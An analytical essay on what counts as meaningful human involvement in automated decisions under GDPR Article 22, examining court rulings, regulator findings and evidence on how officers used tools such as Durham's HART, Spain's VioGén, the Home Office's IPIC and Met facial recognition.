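In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a system that estimates a job-seeker's chances of finding work. It was meant to support advisers, who had to discuss each person's wishes, work history and reasons for unemployment under the service's guidelines. These facts come from *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment that Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, gave two weeks after SCHUFA.

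The Austrian judges adopted the SCHUFA test, holding that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides the person who acts next and thereby significantly affects the individual. They repeated the test in a June 2026 ruling, republished on gesetzefinden.at. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, trace the case law from SCHUFA to this case. The AMS both ran the tool and employed the advisers, so the court evidently didn't think the test required a separate company to supply the score.

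Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the advisers made the decisions themselves. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists the evidence. Advisers had comprehensive training in judging a person's prospects independently and explicit authority to correct the system's value when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers always interviewed the job-seeker before making the assessment.

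Most of this evidence concerns what advisers were able and allowed to do, so it would be the same at a job centre where nobody ever corrected a value. The interview is better evidence because it gives the adviser information that the software doesn't have. A visa caseworker who decides entirely on paper has no comparable source of information and would need to show independent judgement in some other way.

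Two earlier cases about public bodies are less helpful than they first appear. In Italy, the education ministry used software to place teachers and sent thousands of them to the wrong posts. Biber reports that the administrative court for Lazio held in September 2019 that automation could play only an auxiliary role and never replace an official's own inquiry and judgement. This principle is stricter than Article 22, but it rests on the Italian constitution and the right to a fair hearing. The court objected to the absence of an official's judgement, so it did not need to decide how much review would have been enough.

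A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The Dutch government used SyRI to produce reports on people who might be worth investigating for fraud. The judges agreed that a report significantly affected the person it named, but they did not decide whether it was an automated decision under the GDPR, because the answer did not affect their ruling on the legislation.

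### Uber's fraud team in the Amsterdam courts

Courts examined a review team most fully when drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

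On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process Uber defended, in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and internal protocols required the two reviewers to analyse other facts as well. But Uber didn't explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions about these three drivers, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

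Other evidence counted against Uber. The company stated in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users who had committed fraud. Its messages to the three drivers were general and didn't name anything they had done. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the court had no examples or figures of drivers the team had spoken to after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. The court concluded that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Biber adds that the judges considered the team's location in Kraków, although distance from the drivers is weak evidence of how carefully someone reads a file.

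The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. The message he received had also specified the conduct behind the decision. An interview doesn't prove that the reviewers were open to changing their minds, since they could have listened and then confirmed what the software had flagged, but the court didn't require such proof.

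Both courts heard essentially the same account of the process but differed over how much evidence Uber needed to support it. The court of appeal found that Uber had failed to show what the reviewers contributed, not that they had approved every case unread. When an organisation keeps poor records, the first conclusion is much easier to reach. A public body facing the same approach would need evidence from the individual case, such as a note of what the officer checked or a specific reason for the decision, and not just a protocol and two signatures.

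The court gave two other judgments that day, one of them about Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that Ola's drivers wanted access to data that included their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile". According to Biber, the court counted fraud scoring among the automated decisions, eight months before SCHUFA. The case mainly concerned whether such decisions significantly affected drivers and whether Ola could rely on an exception to withhold information, so it adds little about what a human reviewer has to do.

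The Uber drivers did not immediately get the information they wanted after winning their case. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over a different set of account closures. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch regulator took the case and worked with its French counterpart, the CNIL.

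CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the regulators found a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision: temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the published summary doesn't divide the sum between the two breaches. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

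Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also argued that few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, instead reports Uber as saying that it no longer permanently deactivates drivers by automated means alone, which would imply that it once did.

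Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. According to that summary, Uber has stopped the practices.

The fine, though large, provides little guidance on weak human review. The 2023 judgment concerned permanent closures for fraud, for which Uber could at least point to a team in Kraków. The CNIL's account of the fine mentions only temporary blocks that software imposed alone for suspected fraud. If the appeal court upholds the fine, it will confirm that a company can't leave such decisions to software, but it may never have to decide how carefully a reviewer must consider each case.

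In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator argued that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when the case calls for it, PPC Land reports. The second requirement would be difficult to apply to an officer who never overrules a tool, because someone would first have to show that at least one of the tool's recommendations should have been overruled.

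### The ICO's findings on recruitment

The nearest British equivalent to these rulings is the ICO's study of recruitment software, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026). Its key finding was that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The ICO concluded that these employers owed candidates more safeguards than its evidence suggested they were providing.

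Like Arnold & Porter, Technology's Legal Edge's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) and Keystone Law's *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026) emphasise that many employers didn't realise they were making automated decisions. The ICO's executive summary is more cautious and says only that the decisions were probably automated. If the law firms are right, a vague standard could partly explain the mistake. But an employer might also call its software decision-support to avoid the safeguards.

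The finding is weaker evidence than a judgment. More than 30 employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that this was "not an audit or investigation". It doesn't specify what number it means by "many". Employers who volunteer to discuss their hiring software may be more careful than the rest, or may use more of it, so we can't tell from this group how common the problem is.

Timing also complicates the legal position, because the conversations ended in January 2026, when the stricter Article 22 still applied, but the report explains the law through the new Article 22A. The ICO says in *Meaningful human involvement*, the report's section on the test, that its guidance had long required active involvement, so it doesn't regard the standard for reviewers as new.

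Under one of the ICO's recommendations, employers who include meaningful human involvement in a hiring stage must apply it to every candidate in that stage. By the same reasoning, a custody officer who opens the file only when a forecast looks surprising leaves the software to decide about every other suspect, however carefully the officer studies the surprising cases.

### The standing of these rulings in UK courts

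None of the European rulings binds a court in the United Kingdom. Under section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, UK courts don't have to follow judgments that the EU Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020, but they may consider them where relevant. Older EU judgments can still be binding, but none of them is on Article 22, because SCHUFA was the first. The Amsterdam and Austrian judgments are only persuasive because they come from other countries' courts.

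SCHUFA is most likely to be persuasive in disputes about decisions made before 5 February 2026, because the UK and EU articles used the same key words until then. British lawyers took the ruling seriously when it appeared. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that it extends Article 22 to companies that produce scores for others to use. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* emphasises how much the weight given to the score mattered to the outcome.

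The court's view that Article 22 is a general prohibition can't apply to later decisions, because Parliament has replaced the prohibition with safeguards for most data. The court's broad reading of "decision" might still apply, since the UK GDPR still doesn't define the word and the ICO also reads it broadly. A claimant could then argue that a risk score is itself the decision and that no human takes part in calculating it.

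A public body could reasonably answer that, under the new wording, relying heavily on a score does not always make the score the decision. Under Article 22A, courts must consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they assess whether the human involvement was meaningful, so reliance is one factor among several. If heavy reliance always settled the question, courts would have little left to weigh.

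No UK court appears to have decided what makes human involvement meaningful, under either the old article or the new one. The Court of Appeal decided *Bridges*, the 2020 challenge to police facial recognition, on other grounds. The ICO's draft criteria remain the most detailed guidance.

### An officer who reads briefly and agrees

The rulings deal convincingly with clear failures, such as software that blocks an account by itself or a company that can't say what its reviewers did. None of them concerns a reviewer who demonstrably read something, considered it briefly and agreed, such as a custody officer who spends two minutes on a suspect's file, finds nothing that contradicts a high-risk forecast, and sends the case towards prosecution.

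Under the Amsterdam approach, the result would depend on what the force could prove about this suspect's case. A note that the officer had checked the national records and found a recent violent offence would probably help the force a great deal. A note saying "forecast reviewed and accepted" might be no better than Uber's protocol. The ordinary note falls between these, with two sensible lines that the officer could have written after reading either the file or the forecast.

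The SCHUFA approach would give more weight to the officer's habits and could produce the opposite answer. An officer who reads every file and agrees with 95% of high forecasts could satisfy the Amsterdam judges yet still appear to draw strongly on the score. An officer who reads no files but rejects a third of high forecasts out of dislike for the tool could not show the Amsterdam judges any real review, but that record wouldn't match the pattern that made a credit score a decision in its own right.

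Article 22A is closer to the Amsterdam approach, because it asks about human involvement in taking the particular decision. The duty to consider profiling also leaves some room for the SCHUFA approach. A British judge who wanted to use both would need a record of what the officer did in the case and figures on how the officer had treated earlier, similar forecasts.

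## Records of how officers used scores and recommendations

A court judging how an officer had treated earlier forecasts would need to know what the tool advised, what the officer decided and what happened afterwards. The published record of Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) covers forecasts and outcomes in detail but contains almost nothing about officers' decisions. There is little public evidence for the much-quoted rate at which Spain's police accept their domestic violence scores. The useful evidence from the Home Office concerns the steps a caseworker had to take to accept or reject a recommendation.

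### How HART produced a forecast

Cambridge criminologists and Durham Constabulary built HART from about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, following each suspect for two years afterwards. Urwin (2016), a member of the force who had worked on the tool, explains the method in the master's thesis *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. HART consisted of 509 decision trees, each built from a random selection of past cases and of the 34 predictors. The predictors included offending history, age, gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held. Each tree classified the suspect as high, moderate or low risk, and the most common classification became the forecast.

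An officer who saw only that class could not tell how close the vote had been. In one case from 2013, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high, so the model classed the suspect as low risk by two votes. In another, 454 of the 509 trees voted low. An officer had much more reason to question the first forecast than the second. Police later arrested both suspects for serious offences, so both forecasts were wrong.

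An officer could also read intelligence reports and judge their quality, which HART's predictors did not measure. HART only counted the reports, so ten vague tips raised the count more than a single reliable report of violence did.

These forecasts were "wrong" only in a narrow sense, because Urwin counts an arrest as a new offence even if no conviction follows. She looked closely at three of the 108 cases in which HART forecast low risk and a serious offence appeared to follow. Police took no further action against two of the suspects, and a court acquitted the third. Arrests also depend on where police look. Fair Trials quotes a 2017 study of HART that acknowledged the danger of a feedback loop, in which police who concentrate on high-risk postcodes make more arrests there and those arrests feed into later versions of the model.

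### Accuracy and deliberately cautious errors

Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events of 2013, none of which had been used to build it. Its forecasts were correct for 62.8% of them, compared with an estimated 68.5% on the original data. The table shows what followed each type of forecast, as a share of all events that year.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Only a less serious offence | No offence | Total |
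|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| Total | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

The force called a forecast that was too low a "dangerous error" and one that was too high a "cautious error". It considered a low forecast followed by a serious offence the worst dangerous error, and the developers accepted more cautious errors to have fewer such forecasts. In 2013, 25.8% of all events were cautious errors and 11.4% were dangerous errors.

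As a result, high forecasts were usually wrong, and only 34% of them were followed by a serious offence. About 2% of low forecasts were followed by one, which is the basis of the developers' claim that HART was 98% accurate at avoiding the worst error. The claim is true but sounds more impressive than it is. About 88% of suspects that year had no new serious offence, so a tool that rated everyone low risk would have scored 88% on the same measure.

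HART also missed many serious offenders, mostly by forecasting them as moderate risk. Of the cases in which a serious offence followed, it had forecast 53% as high risk, 41% as moderate and 6% as low. The moderate forecasts would have made those suspects eligible for Checkpoint.

The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that high-risk forecasts were accurate 88% of the time. That figure matches the share of high-risk forecasts followed by any new offence, however minor. Just 34% were accurate by HART's own definition of high risk, so an officer who believed the higher figure would have given these forecasts far too much weight.

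These error rates make overrides hard to interpret. If an officer had changed every high forecast in 2013 to moderate, overall accuracy would have risen from 62.8% to about 66.6%, because suspects with high forecasts more often went on to commit a lesser offence than a serious one. But the officer would also have treated as moderate all 931 cases that HART had correctly forecast as high, which would have defeated the purpose of the force's error weighting.

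### Officers' forecasts without sight of the model's

In autumn 2016 Durham asked its custody officers to forecast whether the force would arrest each adult suspect for a new offence within two years, and whether any such offence would be serious. Their answers put the suspect into one of HART's three classes. HART also made a forecast for each suspect, but the force withheld it from the officers so that they could not copy it or try to match it.

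Urwin compared officers' forecasts with HART's for 888 custody events. Officers chose moderate in 63.5% of them, low in 30.1% and high in 6.4%, while HART forecast high in 15.1%. The officer and the model agreed in 56.2% of cases. Oswald and colleagues report slightly different early results from Durham, in which officers chose moderate in 61.4% of forecasts and agreed with the model 55.5% of the time.

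Much of that modest agreement comes from the popularity of the middle category. Given how often each side chose each category in Urwin's sample, their forecasts would have matched in about 45% of cases even if they had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.2.

Officers disagreed with HART most about the suspects it rated high risk. Of those 134 suspects, officers rated 14 high risk, 102 moderate and 18 low. Urwin suggests that officers avoided both extremes because a mistake there would have serious consequences for a future victim or the suspect. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement came from HART's design. The developers had weighted the model to overestimate the number of high-risk suspects, and nobody had asked the officers to do the same.

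Officers also answered the questions in only about 80% of the cases where they could have, and Urwin notes that some may have avoided making forecasts for certain types of suspect. If officers skipped the cases they found hardest, the true level of agreement could have been lower.

The officers hadn't seen HART's forecasts, so none of these figures measures compliance, which is how officers respond to advice. The 55.5% agreement rate therefore doesn't show how often officers followed HART. The same officers might have always or never abandoned their own view if they had seen the forecasts.

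The exercise helps to explain where uneven decisions come from. Officers had not seen the model's forecasts, so their disagreement with it could not have been caused by deference to the tool, dislike of computers or confusion about the law on automated decisions. They assessed the same suspects differently from the model, and would have brought those differences to any later decision about whether to follow it. Urwin thought that some officers might show selective adherence once they could see the forecasts.

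### The accuracy of officers and model after two years

Durham later followed up suspects who had come into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results in which HART was right in 53.8% of cases and the officers in 52.2%.

An officer who always replaced their own forecast with HART's would have been right for 538 of 1,000 suspects, and one who always kept their own would have been right for 522. The difference is small, and neither habit requires any thought about the individual case. The difference was larger for low-risk forecasts, which were right 78.8% of the time when HART made them and 66.5% when officers did.

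Fair Trials' comparison of HART's 53.8% accuracy to flipping a coin is too harsh, because a random choice among the three classes would be right a third of the time. A better comparison is with always predicting "moderate", which would have been right in 48% of the 2013 cases. Both the officers and the model did better than that, though not by much.

Thompson also reports success rates of 89.8% for HART and 81.2% for officers in identifying people who returned to custody for a serious offence. Officers seem unlikely to have achieved this if they chose "high" as rarely as they had in autumn 2016. The figures may measure something looser, such as how often HART or an officer rated a serious offender above low risk.

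Geoffrey Barnes, who helped develop HART and oversaw the follow-up, concluded that experienced officers forecast quite well and that the algorithm did noticeably better. The overall figures support his conclusion about officers more than his conclusion about the algorithm. Other research is more favourable to algorithms. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 31 studies to support their view that such tools are generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement. They also recommend independent evaluation before a force adopts a tool. HART's published tests were not independent, because people involved in building it carried them out.

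### The missing record of decisions in Durham

Once officers could see the forecasts, Durham could have measured compliance by comparing each forecast with the officer's decision. It is unclear when officers began seeing them. Urwin told the BBC that HART had not influenced custody sergeants' decisions during the trial and would probably go live within two or three months. Kent and colleagues say the tool was used between 2018 and 2021, while Thompson reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020. Fair Trials counts assessments from 2016 to 2021.

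The different starting dates are compatible if Fair Trials' total includes the hidden forecasts from the trial. If Kent and colleagues have the right date, every suspect in the accuracy follow-up came into custody before officers were using HART. The 53.8% and 52.2% would then compare two separate forecasters and would not measure how well officers did with the tool's help.

According to Fair Trials, Durham police used HART to assess 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times. Its figures for the three risk classes, including 3,292 high-risk forecasts, add up to 22,665, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Durham had not released figures on how many people it charged or diverted to Checkpoint after an assessment, so nobody outside the force could calculate how often officers followed the forecasts.

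Even those figures might have been misleading for some suspects. In 2018 the university reported in *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that a randomised trial was testing Checkpoint among people with moderate forecasts. Because the trial assigned people to the programme at random, a suspect with a moderate forecast who went to court might have been in the comparison group, and it would be a mistake to count that case as an override.

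### VioGén and the 95% acceptance rate

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form about the attack, the man's behaviour and her circumstances. VioGén adds up weighted indicators and assigns a level of risk, which determines how much police protection she receives. Police had carried out more than 7.1 million of these assessments by January 2025.

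Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, concluded that officers were delegating their judgement to the system. It argued that the law should require independent audits of such a highly automated system, although the relevant Spanish rule covered only full automation. This reasoning resembles that of the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

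The evidence for the 95% figure is much weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona and did not measure it independently, because the Interior Ministry never gave the auditors access to the system's data. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also attributes the figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that Eticas relied on limited available data. The ministry has since revised the form, and a 2019 version added a separate scale for homicide risk.

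Spanish officials more recently gave a similar acceptance rate, about 95%, in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Police practice may have stayed the same for ten years, or the officials may have been repeating the old number.

Eticas also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which differs from saying that officers kept 95% of scores. If 5% of scores changed, every officer might have raised one score in 20, or a few officers might have changed scores often while most never did. Only the second pattern would mean that most officers had stopped using their discretion, and a national average doesn't show which pattern occurred.

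Martínez, García and colleagues confirm that in the version in use until 2024, officers could raise the level of risk but not lower it. An officer who read the file carefully and thought the level too high had to leave it unchanged, and would have appeared in the statistics as accepting it. At most, the 95% figure can show that officers rarely thought a score too low and acted on that view.

Officers may also have influenced the score before it appeared. VioGén combines an officer's answers, some of which require judgement, such as whether a man has shown signs of extreme jealousy. An officer who believes a woman is in great danger can choose the answers that indicate more danger when in doubt, and so get a high score without overriding anything. In British terms this is more than entering data, but it would be hard to argue that it amounts to reviewing the result.

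### Whether Spanish officers should have overridden more often

Careful officers would have a high acceptance rate if the tool were usually right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, considers VioGén one of the best available. Interior Ministry figures in The Star's report show that about 8% of women the tool rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. Most women in both groups did not, although some attacks go unreported and police protection may have prevented others.

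The same report states that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. These were terrible failures, but they don't show that the scores were uninformative. Low scores were less common among the women in the review than among active cases generally. 56% of the women were at the two lowest levels, compared with between 87% and 94% of active cases in Eticas' figures for 2015 to 2021.

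To find out how many scores an attentive officer would have raised, investigators would have to go back to the 55 files and check what each officer knew at the time, because the deaths alone do not show this. If a file contained a credible threat to kill that the form had not captured, leaving the score unchanged looks like automation bias. If it contained only what the form had already counted, a careful officer might also have left the score unchanged.

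Officers may also accept scores because of their workload. Eticas cites 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload, but Eticas had no data on how this affected women's protection. If this is right, workload could explain why the same officers used the same tool differently, even without any vagueness in a legal standard.

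### The current version of VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry has replaced the system that all these figures describe. VioGén-2 went into operation in October 2024, and a new police protocol followed on 1 July 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from the Ministry of Territorial Policy. The protocol itself, the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), gives 30 June as its effective date.

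VioGén-2 removes the lowest risk level, which implied that a woman faced no appreciable risk, even though some women at that level were later seriously attacked. The four remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme. The ministry says that VioGén-2 does not use machine learning and that its thresholds do not change as it operates.

The protocol now defines the officer's role more fully. The officer supervises the system's assessment and adopts the final one, agreeing or disagreeing with the system based on the available information and their own knowledge and experience. Officers can change the result when they have information that justifies it. The definition doesn't limit them to raising scores, but they must also follow the protocol's other rules, so the definition alone doesn't establish that they can now lower scores freely.

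The protocol also tells officers to check information with several sources, including the woman, the man, witnesses and relatives, and to mark as few questions as possible "not known". They can repeat the first assessment as often as necessary before the police report goes to the judge. An officer who gets a low score, interviews a neighbour and fills in the form again may therefore get a high score that needs no override. A future acceptance rate for VioGén-2 would not be comparable with the old 95% unless it accounted for these repeated assessments.

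### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance at the Home Office

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool that recommends which case or action an immigration enforcement caseworker should consider next. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained internal documents about it, including training manuals, through freedom of information requests. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to the manuals, caseworkers had to give a written explanation for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based tool for managing work and said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation individually on its merits.

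That reply is compatible with the reported procedure, since a caseworker might study each recommendation before clicking to accept it. But under this procedure, a caseworker who accepted everything unread would produce the same record. The documents describe how the tool was meant to work, so they can't show how caseworkers used it.

Requiring an explanation only for rejections also gives caseworkers a reason to accept recommendations whether or not they trust the tool. If each explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who rejects 12 recommendations in a day spends an hour writing explanations. Someone with a large backlog might accept doubtful recommendations to save time, which would raise the acceptance rate and make the tool look more reliable than it was.

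It is reasonable to ask caseworkers for reasons when they depart from a recommendation, because the explanations can reveal faults in the tool and having to write them discourages reflexive rejection. Under Article 22A, however, meaningful human involvement is mostly in doubt when caseworkers accept a recommendation. A rule that requires reasons only for departures leaves those acceptances unexplained and documents decisions where human influence is already obvious.

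Override rates also don't capture delays that prioritisation may cause. If caseworkers look mainly at the people IPIC recommends, they never accept or reject a recommendation about those lower on the list, even though a long delay could matter a great deal to someone waiting for a case to move.

### Two hundred overrides among a thousand cases

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice in 1,000 cases and is right in 800 of them. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 200 errors. A second officer, who overrides 200 recommendations at random to look independent, will on average turn 160 correct ones into errors and fix 40 wrong ones, for a total of 200 − 40 + 160 = 320 errors.

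The table compares these two officers with two others who also override 200 cases, and gives each officer's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

| How the officer uses the tool | Override rate | Wrong advice corrected | Correct advice rejected | Total errors | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Overrides 200 cases at random | 20% | 40 | 160 | 320 | 80% | 20% |
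| Overrides 200 cases and is right in half | 20% | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Overrides exactly the 200 wrong cases | 20% | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last three officers have the same override rate and make between 0 and 320 errors. With yes-or-no advice, overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. If a tool is right 80% of the time, an officer must therefore be much better than chance at recognising its mistakes. Improving on the tool's advice is even harder with three risk classes, because an officer can correctly reject "high" and then choose the wrong one of the other two.

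An override rate alone can't prove that an officer's review was meaningful. If 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an officer could override 20% of the recommendations by reading the files carefully or by choosing at random. An officer who overrides none may have read nothing, or may have examined all 1,000 files and failed to recognise any of the mistakes.

The error count doesn't show whether an officer was meaningfully involved either, because an officer can be fully involved in a decision and still be mistaken. The officer in the third row exercised independent judgement in at least some cases but made as many errors as the one who accepted everything. A force might reasonably question whether the review was worth that officer's time, but it could not call the decisions automated merely because the review did not improve them.

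### Data that could show whether review was meaningful

Durham's blind forecasts come closest to what an auditor would need, because they recorded what officers thought before any advice could influence them. However, Durham did not then show each officer HART's forecast and record the decision that followed. Officers gave lower ratings to 120 suspects whom HART rated high. If officers had seen HART's forecasts and then moved 110 of these suspects to high without opening another record, that would be strong evidence of deference. If they had moved none and looked at nothing further, that would suggest reflexive rejection.

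The record would therefore also have to show what the officer did between seeing the forecast and deciding. Computer logs can show which documents an officer opened and for how long. They can't show that the officer thought about the contents, but they can rule out review when an officer approved a case without opening the file. A specific reason, such as "Recent conviction for violence in another force area, not in HART's data", adds something that someone else can check and that the logs lack, provided that officers give reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. The ALGO-CARE checklist that Oswald and colleagues propose for forces covers whether an officer retains discretion, and records like these would show whether the officer used it.

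Auditors would then need an independent way to tell good advice from bad. For a benefits claim, a second official could decide a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is less reliable. If an officer raised a woman's risk level from low to high and police protection then kept her safe for the next year, the justified override would look like a mistake.

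The results would have to cover individual officers as well as the whole organisation. If one officer accepts every forecast and another rejects every one, both without considering the case, and they handle equal numbers of cases, their combined override rate is 50%, which could look like balanced judgement. Detecting selective adherence would also require breaking the results down by the direction of the advice and the type of suspect. An officer might follow high forecasts for young men and dismiss them for older women with similar records, and an auditor would see this only by comparing how the officer treated the same advice in each group.

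## What researchers and inquiries saw officers do

Case records rarely show what an officer did between receiving a recommendation and acting on it. Researchers observed this directly during the Metropolitan Police's trials of live facial recognition. Others interviewed police about forecasting tools, and in 2026 several official inquiries examined how West Midlands Police came to use false information from a chatbot.

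### From alert to identity check

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with photographs on a police watchlist. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested it ten times between 2016 and 2019, during real operations in which officers could stop and arrest people. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six tests, in Stratford, Soho and Romford. Fussey attended the briefings and debriefings, watched the operators in the control room and talked to officers on the street.

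The software gave each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1 and raised an alert at 0.55 or above. An operator in the control room then compared the two images and decided whether they probably showed the same person. If so, the operator radioed a description to officers nearby, who looked for the person and checked their identity. The operator's role was partly a legal precaution, because the old restriction on solely automated police decisions still applied.

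The software raised 46 alerts over the six deployments. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one for a person officers had already checked that day. The table shows what happened after the other 42.

| Deployment | Alerts | No attempt to stop the person | Person lost in the crowd | Stopped, match wrong | Stopped, match right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
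| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers tried to stop someone after 26 of the 42 alerts. They checked the identity of 22 people, and 14 of those were not the person on the watchlist. The software matched the other eight correctly, but one of them was no longer wanted and was still listed only because the watchlist was out of date.

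Nobody checked the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected, so some of those rejections may have been mistakes. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong alerts that officers acted on, was still at least 47%. The share is lowest if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong and the software had correctly matched all four people lost in the crowd. In that case, the software produced 30 wrong alerts and officers acted on 14 of them.

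Operators were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely to be right than wrong, but just eight of the 22 matches that led to an identity check (36%) were right. With so few checks, that could be bad luck. If each match had had an even chance of being right, eight or fewer would have been right about one time in seven.

### The presumption to intervene

Officers acted on all five Stratford alerts in the table, and every alert was wrong. They first rejected an alert about halfway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Operators became more confident about rejecting matches after that, but Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene", in which officers normally responded to an alert by stopping the person.

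One cause was that operators sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still comparing the images. This gave the operators time to think and their colleagues a better chance of finding the person. Officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was not credible. At the last deployment, the control room also adopted a policy of intervening whenever its own staff disagreed.

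In Stratford, officers had little time because the street teams stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. During one Soho deployment, the radio and tablets failed, so the operator left the van and followed a matched person on foot. The match was wrong, and a later review found important differences between the two images.

In Romford, the street teams also had handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The force intended the devices partly as a second check on the operators' decisions. Street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. At the last deployment they made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. In one of those two cases, they arrested a wanted person after the control room had rejected the match.

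A second check can make wrong stops more common if either person can order a stop alone. If the operator and the street officer each independently accept 40% of wrong alerts, 16% of wrong alerts would lead to a stop when both must agree, and 64% when either can act alone. Letting either person act also catches more people who are wanted, so a force has to decide which error matters more. The Met seems to have ended up letting either person act without deliberately choosing that rule.

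The devices also displayed possible matches that scored below the 0.55 threshold. The street teams therefore chose from a longer and less reliable list than the operators did, and usually had less time to examine it.

One of the wrong stops involved a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed he was not the person on the watchlist. The street team had acted on the match shown on its own device, and the control room judged the match not credible only after the stop had begun. Under the ICO's current draft criteria, a review should happen while it can still affect the outcome. The control room's review came too late for that, although the officers on the street could look at the images themselves.

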